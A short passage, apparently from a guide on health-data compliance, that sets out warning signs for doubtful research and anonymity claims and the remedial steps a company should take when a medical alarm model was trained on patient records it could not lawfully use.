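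A claim that a project is research is doubtful when the project has no protocol, no plan to publish and a timetable set by the sales department. An untested claim of anonymity is also doubtful, particularly if patients still have permanent codes or the claim was first made after a regulator's letter.

If the group finds such a fault, it should suspend the next round of training, work out which versions of the alarm were trained on the affected records, and tell any hospital that bought one of those versions. It should immediately block further use of the records but keep the documents that show what happened. It can then erase the data it has no legal basis to keep and retrain the alarm on the records it can still lawfully use.
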